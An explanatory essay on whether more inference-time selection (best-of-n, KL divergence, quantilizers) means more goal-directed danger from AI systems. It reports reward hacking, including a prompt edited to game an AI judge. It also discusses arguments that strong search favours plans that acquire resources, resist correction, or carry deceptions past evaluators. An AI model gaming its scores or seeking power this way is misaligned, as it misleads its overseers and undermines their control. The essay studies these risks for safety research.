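# Whether the amount of inference-time optimization tracks goal-directed danger

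## What selection bits and divergence measure

Inference-time optimization means using more computation while a trained AI model runs to get better outputs, without changing the model's parameters. For example, a language model can write 1,000 answers to a request instead of one, and a program then keeps the answer with the highest score. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is more dangerous than generating a single answer, and about whether the amount of searching indicates how much more dangerous it is.

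Selecting among a model's attempts can produce large practical gains. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each programming problem eight times and used tests to choose among the attempts. It essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one of four coding benchmarks and outperformed it on the other three.

### Base policy, proxy and search

The *base policy* is the model's probability distribution over answers to a given prompt, before any selection or search. An ordinary answer is one draw from this distribution. The amount of optimization is always measured relative to the base policy, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers from a careful model counts as the same amount of selection as keeping the best of 1,000 from a reckless one.

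The score used to select an answer is a *proxy* because it stands in for what people want, which is hard to measure. For a chatbot, the proxy is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings. For code, it may be the number of tests a program passes.

*Best-of-n*, the simplest way to optimize a proxy, draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Search over plans chooses among courses of action before the system acts. Some search methods also score unfinished plans, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version on software agents, whose actions permanently change the environment. The model drafts two or four plans and carries out only the one it picks.

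*Overoptimization* is the stage at which a proxy still rises while the true objective falls. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended task, and it can leave the quality of the work unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an edited prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, and the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

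### The numbers for the best of 1,000

*Bits of selection* are the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates the system searches for each one it keeps, so each doubling of the pool adds one bit. Picking the best of 1,000 answers is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits of selection, whatever the answers contain.

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* compares two distributions, here the outputs of the optimized policy and those of the base policy. The *density ratio* of an output is how many times more likely it is under the optimized policy than under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the optimized policy produces. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of optimizing proxies, uses this divergence to measure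 how much optimization has taken place, and the average of the true objective to measure how well it worked.

The usual formula for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this comes to 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits, almost 1.5 bits less than the 9.97 bits of selection for the same procedure.

Ranking everything the base policy could write by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, shows where the difference comes from. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The winner of n draws lies below a point u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of winners at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio. The ratio reaches its maximum of n only at the very top of the scale, and most winners land slightly lower. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, and multiplying it by the exponent n − 1 gives the correction in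 the formula. With 1,000 draws, the winner misses the top thousandth of the base policy's range about 37% of the time. So log₂ n is the logarithm of the density ratio at its peak, and the KL divergence is the logarithm averaged over where winners land.

The gap closes if the program instead keeps drawing until it gets an answer from the top thousandth and returns that one. Every answer it returns then has a density ratio of exactly 1,000, so the divergence is ln 1,000, which is the full 6.91 nats or 9.97 bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the divergence equals the logarithm of one over the acceptance rate. This procedure also takes 1,000 draws on average, so the two methods differ in divergence by about a nat despite using the same average number of draws.

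| Candidates (n) | Bits of selection | Usual KL formula, nats | Usual KL formula, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

For several years papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit) however many samples the program draws, because further draws barely change the result once the program has almost certainly found the better output. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats.

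The formula works well when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 samples, that bound is about two million times δ, so it is small only if δ is far below one in two million. Long free-form answers generally meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. For prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at around 20 samples.

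The difference between selection bits and divergence matters for any pass-or-fail score. If half of a model's programs already pass the tests, and selection uses only the test results, then the best of 1,000 attempts diverges from the base policy by at most one bit. Selection bits, which measure how much selection took place, would come to about ten, because they depend on the number of candidates and not on how far selection moved the outputs.

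Selection bits and divergence both grow slowly with the number of samples. OpenAI calculates that best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats of divergence. Its reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach roughly that divergence before the true objective began to fall. In the same post, OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal", since a nat from one method may not have the same effect as a nat from another. Mroueh and Nitsure nevertheless use these divergences to derive upper bounds on the gain in reward in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

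### An older measure, on outcomes

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a way to measure optimization in bits. It considers the share of all possible outcomes that the optimizer would rank at least as high as the one it reached. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, so a share of one in a million gives about 20 bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, the measure replaces the share with the probability of doing at least as well without an optimizer.

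Under this definition, bits measure outcomes in the world, whereas selection bits and KL divergence measure the model's output, so the two can differ greatly. A program that keeps the best of 1,000 phrasings for a birthday card applies about ten bits of selection and barely changes the world. An engineer who follows a single unselected answer, with zero bits of selection, might put a power station into a state that would otherwise have been extremely unlikely. Outcome bits also don't measure the stakes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch decides whether the world survives, nobody knows which way it is set, and forcing it to the right setting counts as one bit.

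The outcome measure also needs a preference ordering. In best-of-n, the proxy provides one. For an agent already acting in the world, an observer has to infer the ordering from behaviour and then use the same evidence to estimate the agent's optimization power. Yudkowsky accepts that exact values can't be calculated for most real problems and offers the definition as an ideal to approximate.

Readers of the post raised objections that still apply. One pointed out that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals, so a high figure doesn't necessarily indicate intelligence. Another complained that the metric leaves out the number of trials. A further comment distinguishes power, which an observer can judge from results without knowing how the search works, from effort, which depends on the particular searcher and the resources it uses. By that distinction, bits of selection measure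 effort, while Yudkowsky's bits measure power.

An ordering also contains no information about how much better one outcome is than the next, so moving up one place counts the same whether the improvement is trivial or enormous. *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 follow-up to earlier attempts at repair, looked for a measure that accounts for the size of the improvement. The requirements included that the measure be positive exactly when expected utility rises, and that its value for a distribution be the average of its values for the outcomes. The natural requirements conflicted, and one proposal that met the others had to give up the averaging. Bits of optimization therefore have no agreed general definition, even though the arithmetic for best-of-n is simple.

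### Long reasoning and agents

In best-of-n sampling, someone chooses the number of candidates, n, but many current systems use extra computation in ways that have no such number. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lengthening a single line of reasoning, completing many answers and then combining or choosing among them, and scoring partial answers to decide which to extend. It warns against treating these as interchangeable amounts of one budget. Of these methods, only sampling complete answers has an obvious count of candidates.

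A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it replies. Because it produces only one draft, n is 1 and the bits of selection are zero, even though the working may contain twenty plans, with reasons for dropping nineteen of them. The plans are not independent draws, because the model produced the seventh with the first six already in its context, so the choice can't simply be counted as one in twenty, or 4.3 bits. KL divergence doesn't settle how much selection took place either, because its size depends on the reference policy. It is zero if the reference is the reasoning model itself, since a single long answer is an ordinary draw from that model, but positive if the reference is the same model with its reasoning switched off.

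Selection bits are harder to count for agents, which act, observe the result and act again, sometimes for hours. Wahi treats the whole trajectory as one output, which is coherent so long as the environment and the available actions stay fixed. But an agent that has already sent an email cannot discard the attempt and draw another. The computing budget is not a substitute for n either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, parallel sampling with four times the normal token allowance generates only three candidates, or 1.58 bits, on mathematics and programming problems and reserves the rest of the allowance for choosing among them.

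*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to estimate an "effective n". It uses Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a difference in rating corresponds to the odds of winning. If attempts are independent and ties do not occur, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with odds of n to m, which is a lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m) points. A gain of 400 points is then worth ten times as many independent attempts, or 3.3 bits. The paper applies this measure to four agents working with up to 100 million tokens per task. At first some of them improved faster than independent sampling would have, but by the largest budgets all of them were improving more slowly than it would have. The method requires a score for every intermediate submission, and it compares systems only by that score, so two systems with the same effective n could behave quite differently.

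*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a divergence that is closer to the original idea. For a number M, it adds up any amount by which each output's probability under the optimized policy exceeds M times its base probability. The M at which this total falls to a chosen tolerance indicates the minimum number of base samples any procedure needs to imitate the optimized policy within that tolerance. This could in principle assign an effective n to an agent, but it would require estimating the probabilities of whole trajectories under both policies, which is difficult when trajectories are very long.

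### Lost quality and goal-directed danger

*Goal-directed danger* is the risk that a system finds and carries out effective steps toward an outcome people do not want, including gaining resources or resisting correction. This definition concerns behaviour and does not assume feelings or conscious intent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also defines agency by behaviour, as consistently steering outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. A chess program that reliably checkmates any opponent meets that definition but is harmless. According to the same work, the danger comes from combining goal-directed behaviour with other capabilities.

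Researchers have not agreed on how to measure goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure that applies to a known utility function or a class of candidate functions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in that definition and concludes that no objective measurement is possible. That conclusion may be too strong, but nobody has a standard scale of danger to plot bits or nats against.

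Experimenters usually plot output quality. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human raters and supplies the labels for training a proxy. The experimenters then optimize against the proxy and record the gold score. When that score falls, the outputs have become worse by the gold model's standard, perhaps because they are padded, evasive or wrong. A falling score is not evidence that the system has started to gather resources or avoid correction.

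A system can do excellent work and still be dangerous, since competent and helpful behaviour may be useful to it in pursuing some other objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point, calling task success an increasingly weak signal of alignment as systems become more capable. Most experiments on the amount of optimization measure quality, so using their results as evidence about danger requires a further argument about what kind of failure the extra optimization produces.

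According to the *magnitude view*, more bits of selection, or a larger divergence from the base policy, mean more goal-directed danger. One objection is that what the system selects for matters more than how hard it selects. Other critics give priority to the *horizon*, which is how far into the future the optimization counts consequences. Some stress the *generality of the search*, which is the range of actions, means and domains it can draw on.

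## The case that more selection means more risk

A theorem supports the magnitude view. Whatever score a program uses, keeping the best of n candidates makes a harmful output at most n times as likely as under the base policy, so the upper limit on the risk rises with n. Supporters also make a less exact but more alarming argument about hard tasks. Plans that achieve something difficult are rare, so a program needs strong selection to find one, and harmful plans may outnumber good ones among those that work.

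### The n-fold ceiling

Suppose a single draw from the base policy is harmful with probability p. Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n candidates is harmful. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds np. So if P is the probability that the selected output is harmful,

P ≤ np.

This proof doesn't depend on which proxy is used, so the ceiling holds even if an adversary designs the proxy to rank every harmful output above every harmless one. In that case, P is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling also holds for every set of outputs, so it covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for.

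An output with a one-in-a-billion chance has 29.9 bits of improbability. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples can remove at most 9.97 of those bits, which raises its chance to at most one in a million. Each further bit of selection doubles that maximum.

The ceiling on harm from best-of-n sampling is n times p, the base policy's own rate of harm, so it becomes uninformative as n approaches 1/p. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, the ceiling for best-of-1,000 is 100%, and an adversarial score would produce harm 63% of the time. The ceiling also offers little protection when the base policy is untrustworthy, because it rises with p.

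It also applies to each request separately. If p is one in a billion, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about one harmful answer every 1,000 days with single draws. With best-of-1,000 and the worst possible score, one that always picks a harmful answer when there is one, it would produce about one a day.

### Quantilizers

The same reasoning covers any policy whose density ratio is limited, meaning that no output is more than M times as likely as it was under the base policy. No set of outputs can then be more than M times as likely either, so P ≤ Mp. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an agent design on this fact in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the paper.

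Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. A program that keeps drawing answers until one falls in the top thousandth is a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

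MIRI gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would accept a market crash as a side effect, because its utility function doesn't penalize one. Human traders very rarely crash the market, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely crash it either.

The guarantee takes one line to derive. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and gives the others zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

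expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harm is.

Taylor also proved that, among all policies that satisfy this inequality for every non-negative cost, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the inequality. The density ratio must therefore be at most 1/q everywhere. Within that limit, a policy gets the most expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as allowed, working down from the top until the probabilities sum to 1.

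Best-of-1,000 and the 0.001-quantilizer have the same guarantee because both have a largest density ratio of 1,000. The quantilizer's average choice is at a slightly higher percentile of the base policy's proxy scores, the 99.95th compared with the 99.90th for best-of-1,000.

The theorem assumes that the score can leave out harms but not benefits. To test this assumption, Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) divides the value of an action into an explicit score and a hidden part. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part is never positive. If hidden losses are bounded, even a full maximizer has a guarantee, and maximizing may be the better choice. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. That distribution's average may be acceptable only because enormous benefits offset enormous harms, and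 a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey considers this last case an apt model of fully general, autonomous tasks. If so, quantilizers have no guarantee on the tasks where people would most want protection.

MIRI acknowledges another weakness, which appears when an agent makes repeated decisions. If each of k decisions has a density ratio of at most M, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach Mᵏ. An agent that takes 20 steps and keeps the best of 8 options at each one applies only 3 bits of selection per step, but up to 60 bits over the full sequence, which is a density ratio of more than a billion billion.

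In one of Taylor's examples, a program buys or sells one share every minute. Its base policy is a coin flip, so selection can at most double the probability of any single choice. Another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros, and runs the result as software after a million choices. By choosing the right sequence, the trading program could write and launch a dangerous AI. Quantilizing whole sequences would avoid this problem, but the program would then need to rank complete courses of action before starting.

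A developer can build a quantilizer for single outputs by taking a language model as the base distribution, estimating the score that marks its top 1%, and sampling until an answer reaches that score. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, which understates how practical the quantilizer is for single outputs.

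### Why average divergence guarantees little

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually know its KL divergence from the base policy but not its largest density ratio. KL divergence also gives an upper bound on harm, though a much weaker one. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves a general inequality that includes this bound as a special case.

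The proof has two steps. The first sorts all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless, and ignores every other difference between them. Discarding information can only make two distributions look more alike, so the divergence between the sorted versions is no larger than the original:

KL ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

The second step simplifies the right-hand side. The sum P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) is never below −ln 2, and the term −(1 − P) ln(1 − p) is never negative. That leaves KL ≥ P ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

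P ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

If p is one in a billion and the KL divergence is 10 nats, the ceiling on the chance of harm is (10 + 0.69)/20.72, or about 0.52. Best-of-60,000 also has a divergence of about 10 nats, but the n-fold rule caps its chance of harm at 60,000 in a billion, or 0.00006, which is lower by a factor of more than 8,000.

Some policies come close to the higher ceiling, so the gap is not the result of a careless proof. One such policy would follow the base policy half the time and produce something harmful the other half. This would make harmful outputs 500 million times as likely, yet the policy's divergence would be only 9.67 nats, slightly less than that of best-of-60,000. The natural logarithm of 500 million is only about 20, and half of the outputs have that ratio, so they add about 10 nats to the average.

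| Policy, with p = one in a billion | KL, nats | Largest density ratio | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 60,000 | 10.00 | 60,000 | 0.00006 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 | 10.00 | 22,026 | 0.00002 |
| Half base policy, half harmful outputs | 9.67 | 500 million | 0.5 |
| Any policy with this divergence | 10.00 | no limit | 0.52 |

Best-of-1,000 guarantees a chance of harm of at most one in a million, though its KL divergence is 5.91 nats. A limit on KL divergence alone would have to be below about six millionths of a nat to give the same guarantee.

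So the guarantee comes from the largest density ratio, and average divergence contributes very little to it. This is a precise reason to accept OpenAI's warning that nats from different methods are not equivalent. It is also a reason to measure the risk of best-of-n in bits of selection, since they track the largest density ratio.

Penalizing unusual actions does not automatically restore the guarantee. Carey points out that an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for improbability still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the base policy would have taken that action once in a million times, the action's density ratio is a million. Penalizing KL divergence itself works better when scores have a limited range. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score, which keeps the density ratio finite. But this protection comes from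 the limited scores and the exact form of the policy. Readers can't infer either from a reported divergence of 10 nats.

### Rare plans

The n-fold ceiling limits good outputs as well as harmful ones. If the base policy writes a working plan once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 finds one at most once in a million runs. If a working plan has base probability g, a program has to draw about 1/g candidates for a 63% chance of seeing one. Drawing that many raises the ceiling on harm to p/g, where p is the base probability of a harmful plan. The ceiling is therefore useful only if harmful plans are much rarer under the base policy than good ones.

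On hard tasks, more selection may mean more risk. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plausible plans involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and take more bits to specify than effective pursuit of a goal does.

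If Wentworth is right, the danger is in the list of plans before any system chooses or carries one out. An AI that only wrote plans would still be likely to offer a harmful one. People could inspect the plans first, but they would have to recognize the harmful ones reliably, and they might have to read an enormous number before finding a good one.

In a comment on the post, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a plan for a chaotic world cannot list a response to every possible observation, because there are too many. A workable plan is more likely to include an instruction to run a reasoning system that responds to events as they happen. Soares grants that a cancer cure might not need this, since very fast trial and error could be enough. But if a plan does include such an instruction, the system could do much more optimization when it runs than went into selecting the plan.

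The argument's implications for sampling depend on what "most plans" means. Another commenter points out that the proportions change with how the AI's output reaches the world. If the output is a chemical to inject into a patient, a molecule that cures the disease is a far simpler solution than one that first takes over a laboratory. If the output is a program running on a server, the program has to gain some influence before it can treat anybody. Best-of-n samples from the base policy, so the proportions that matter are the ones in that policy. For a language model trained on human writing, plans that people would write make up a much larger share of the samples than of all possible plans. Wentworth's argument is therefore more persuasive for searches that go far beyond what the model would ordinarily write than for the best of a few dozen drafts.

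Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects that the same argument could be made about every difficult task. "Cure cancer" could be replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster", yet chess programs search intensively and harm nobody. Ngo guesses that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but is willing to assume that it holds for taking over the galaxy. So the rarity of good plans is not enough to make a search dangerous, and anyone making the argument has to explain where between these cases the danger begins.

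### Whether a good evaluator solves the problem

Another reply in the same discussion accepts that good plans are rare but denies that this matters much. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if 1% of plans are good, and about 33 bits if only one in ten billion is. The commenter saw no clear qualitative difference between the two numbers. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can connect that judgement to an optimizer, for instance by training a network to imitate human judgements and then using its output as the reward for reinforcement learning.

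An opponent answered that judging the plans would take too long. If a person needs 10 hours to assess a plan, assessing 100 million of them takes about 100,000 years. Even that figure is too low, because 33 bits means about 10 billion plans, which would take more than 11 million years. The first commenter replied that evaluators don't have to wait for a complete success. They can say which of two failures is closer to what they want, as people did when they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing pairs of video clips. Such comparisons let a learning system improve long before it produces a good plan.

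The opponent still doubted that this would work in general. A Go program that beats an expert AI once in 100,000 games may not be close to winning half of them, because its losses may have a common cause that selection among its games cannot remove. Similarly, an AI might keep proposing power-seeking plans because of how it generates plans, and the rare exceptions might be luck.

The commenter who gave the figure of 33 bits later called it far too optimistic and gave a 50% interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits. No program could supply even 1,000 bits by drawing complete plans and keeping the best, because that would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. A program would have to improve plans step by step or change the model through training. The n-fold ceiling would be useless in either case, so this optimistic reply depends entirely on the evaluator.

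A further objection is that the same evaluator can be excellent or useless, depending on how many harmful plans there are for each good one. Suppose it accepts one harmful plan in a million. With 100 harmful plans for each good one, it would let through about 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. With 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for each good one, it would let through 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for every good one.

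Its defender answered that evaluators can be combined. A check that wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 128 provides at most 7 bits, but people can double-check their answers and consult other sources. If the errors were independent, five such checks would provide 35 bits, enough for the original 33-bit problem. The counter-reply was that the errors are not independent. If one harmful plan in 10,000 contains a deception that gets past every available check, no number of checks can provide more than about 13 bits.

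This makes the disagreement partly empirical. More selection helps as long as evaluators make different mistakes, but once only their shared mistakes remain, more searching mainly finds more plans that exploit those mistakes.

### Setting the limit by the reliability of the goal

If developers know how unreliable their evaluators are, they can limit selection accordingly. Alignment researchers have proposed measuring how well the AI's representation of its goal matches the real goal and choosing q based on the result, an approach they call *soft optimization*.

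A simple version uses the average error of the proxy. Suppose that, over the base policy's outputs, the proxy differs from the true value by k on average. The cost guarantee applies to errors as it does to any other non-negative quantity, so the average error over a quantilizer's choices is at most k/q. Therefore

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

Choosing from a smaller top fraction q raises the average proxy score but also raises the possible error. If the proxy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed average true value is highest at q = √(2k), where k is the average error. When k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1, which is only 3.3 bits of selection and guarantees an average true value of at least 0.90. At q = 0.001, the guarantee falls to about −4, far below the 0.495 for simple imitation. Reducing the average error a hundredfold lowers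 the best q only tenfold, which adds another 3.3 bits.

These limits are strict because the calculation assumes that all the error is in the highest-scoring outputs and always raises their scores. Real proxies may be much better, depending partly on how heavy-tailed their errors are. A more elaborate version of the proposal represents uncertainty about people's goals as a probability distribution over utility functions. It uses held-out data or statistical learning theory to bound the error of that distribution, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. This policy is often, but not always, a quantilizer.

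The proposal gives developers a reason to choose a particular limit, whereas the original quantilizer left q to their judgement. The main difficulty is measurement. Theoretical bounds on error can be very loose. One put the error of a handwritten-digit classifier at about 16% when the estimated true error was 1.8%. Held-out data give tighter estimates, but they require knowing the true value of each example, which is hard to obtain for ambitious plans. Developers would also be tempted to exceed the limit slightly whenever doing so improved performance, and the harm might become obvious only after they had gone too far.

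### Capping, predicting and causing

Arguments about the amount of selection often run together three claims: that it caps risk, that it predicts risk, and that it causes risk.

The claim about capping is a theorem, but it gives only the worst case. If the chance p that a single draw is harmful is one in a billion, best-of-1,000 has a chance of harm somewhere between zero and one in a million, and the theorem doesn't narrow that range. Using it also requires a reliable estimate of p. Testers who saw no harmful output in three billion draws could be 95% confident that p was below one in a billion, if they would have recognized the harm.

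The amount of selection predicts danger if systems that use more of it tend to be more dangerous, whatever the reason. For example, developers might reserve heavy search for difficult tasks in which the AI has access to money and powerful tools. The amount of selection would then help an inspector decide which systems to examine first, even if the access created all the danger and reducing n would not make any system safer. Neither the n-fold ceiling nor the rare-plans argument shows that this pattern exists.

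Selection causes risk if raising n, with everything else held fixed, makes harm more likely. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful. If the harmful outputs have the highest scores, best-of-2 raises the chance of harm to 1.99%. If scores are unrelated to harm, the chance stays at 1%. If the harmful outputs have the lowest scores, the winner is harmful only if both draws are, so the chance falls to 0.01%. The ceiling is 2% in all three cases. The rare-plans argument is meant to show that, for sufficiently demanding tasks, harmful plans will be among the highest-scoring.

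## The objection that what is selected for matters more

Critics of the magnitude view object that bits of selection and KL divergence measure how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, but not in which direction. A proxy that scores every answer two points above its true value gets every score wrong, but it ranks answers exactly as the true objective does, so the best of 1,000 by proxy score is also the best by true value. As Wahi points out, drawing more samples cannot systematically lower the true reward under such a proxy. A proxy that gives every answer the negative of its true value would always select the worst of the 1,000. For long free-form answers, both procedures apply the same number of bits and have the same KL divergence.

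Real proxies fall between these extremes. In the critics' view, the effect of more selection depends on which outputs a proxy overrates, by how much, and whether the search can find them.

### Two ways to raise the same score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters or a reward model score highly. Commenters on Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) debated whether this training does more damage than filtering a model's outputs by the same score. One of them, Erik Jenner, gave an example with two positively correlated traits, X and Y, that both follow a bell curve. The proxy measures X, and Y could be something people care about, such as truthfulness.

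Suppose that traits X and Y each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. If we pick the output with the highest X out of 1,000, its X will be 3.24 on average. Selection doesn't change the relationship between the traits, so its Y will average half of that, or 1.62. Training could instead raise the average X to 3.24 and leave the average Y at 0.

If training shifts the averages by x and y and keeps the spread and the correlation ρ unchanged, then

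KL = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

| Change to the base policy | Average X | Average Y | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 1,000 on X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Shift X and Y together | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Shift only X, to the same score | 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Shift only X, at the same divergence | 2.98 | 0 | 5.91 |
| Raise X and lower Y equally | 1.72 | −1.72 | 5.91 |

A divergence of 5.91 nats is therefore compatible with a large gain in Y, no gain, or a large loss. But divergence does partly reflect the broken correlation, because reaching an X of 3.24 takes 1.75 nats more if Y stays unchanged than if it rises too. With a correlation of 0.9, shifting X alone that far would take 27.6 nats, so a strict KL limit makes it hard to separate traits that are closely linked in the base policy.

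Jenner was unsure what kind of shift RLHF produces in practice. Shlegeris argued that training with a KL penalty should ideally end with the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the score. In this example, that reweighting would raise X and Y together, at 5.25 nats. Shlegeris concluded that we can't tell whether training or best-of-n does more damage at a given score without knowing more about the joint distribution of the score and true utility.

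Another commenter, Sam Marks, worked with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas on a case in which training does worse than filtering. One component of their toy model produces outputs that are both true and persuasive, a second contributes only truth, and a third only persuasiveness. Raters can measure only persuasiveness. Filtering tends to keep samples in which the first component did well, so truth improves too. Training changes the weight on each component. If the third component adds the most persuasiveness, training gives it all the weight, and average truth falls to zero. Paul Christiano replied that this depends on a limit in the toy model, which cannot increase truth and persuasiveness at once. Marks also doubted that the example explained much of the overoptimization people observe, since best-of-n causes overoptimization too.

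### Heavy-tailed errors

A single large scoring error can decide the outcome. In the same discussion, the commenter LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. If all sentences start out equally likely, sampling from those that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 attempts. Training with a KL penalty divides each score by the penalty's strength before the exponential reweighting. If the strength is below about 7,200, the adversarial sentence makes up more than half of the output. At 7,200, a sentence scoring 100 becomes only 1.4% more likely relative to one scoring 0, so the training has almost no useful effect.

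Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind, treating the proxy as the sum of true utility and an error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, whereas bell curves are *light-tailed* and produce extreme values far less often.

To see how the proof works, take a base policy whose chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Choose a very high t, and let a new policy score above t with probability 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of that line. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they contribute more than 10 to the average. The divergence is roughly the probability of producing such an output times the logarithm of its density ratio:

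KL ≈ (10/t) × ln(10t²).

At t = 1,000, the new policy produces these outputs 1% of the time and diverges by about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 times and diverges by about 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by more than 10 in both cases, and a larger t allows a gain of a million in the same way. The divergence approaches zero because the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. If the chance of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however high t was.

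A higher score doesn't always mean higher true utility. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only slightly when the divergence is small. So if utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy score, almost no divergence, and no more utility than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

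The result is different if utility has no upper limit and the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, as a bell curve is. The true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty then keeps rising as developers loosen the penalty, so a larger divergence goes with a better outcome.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Developers can also rule them out by capping the reward, though capping has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

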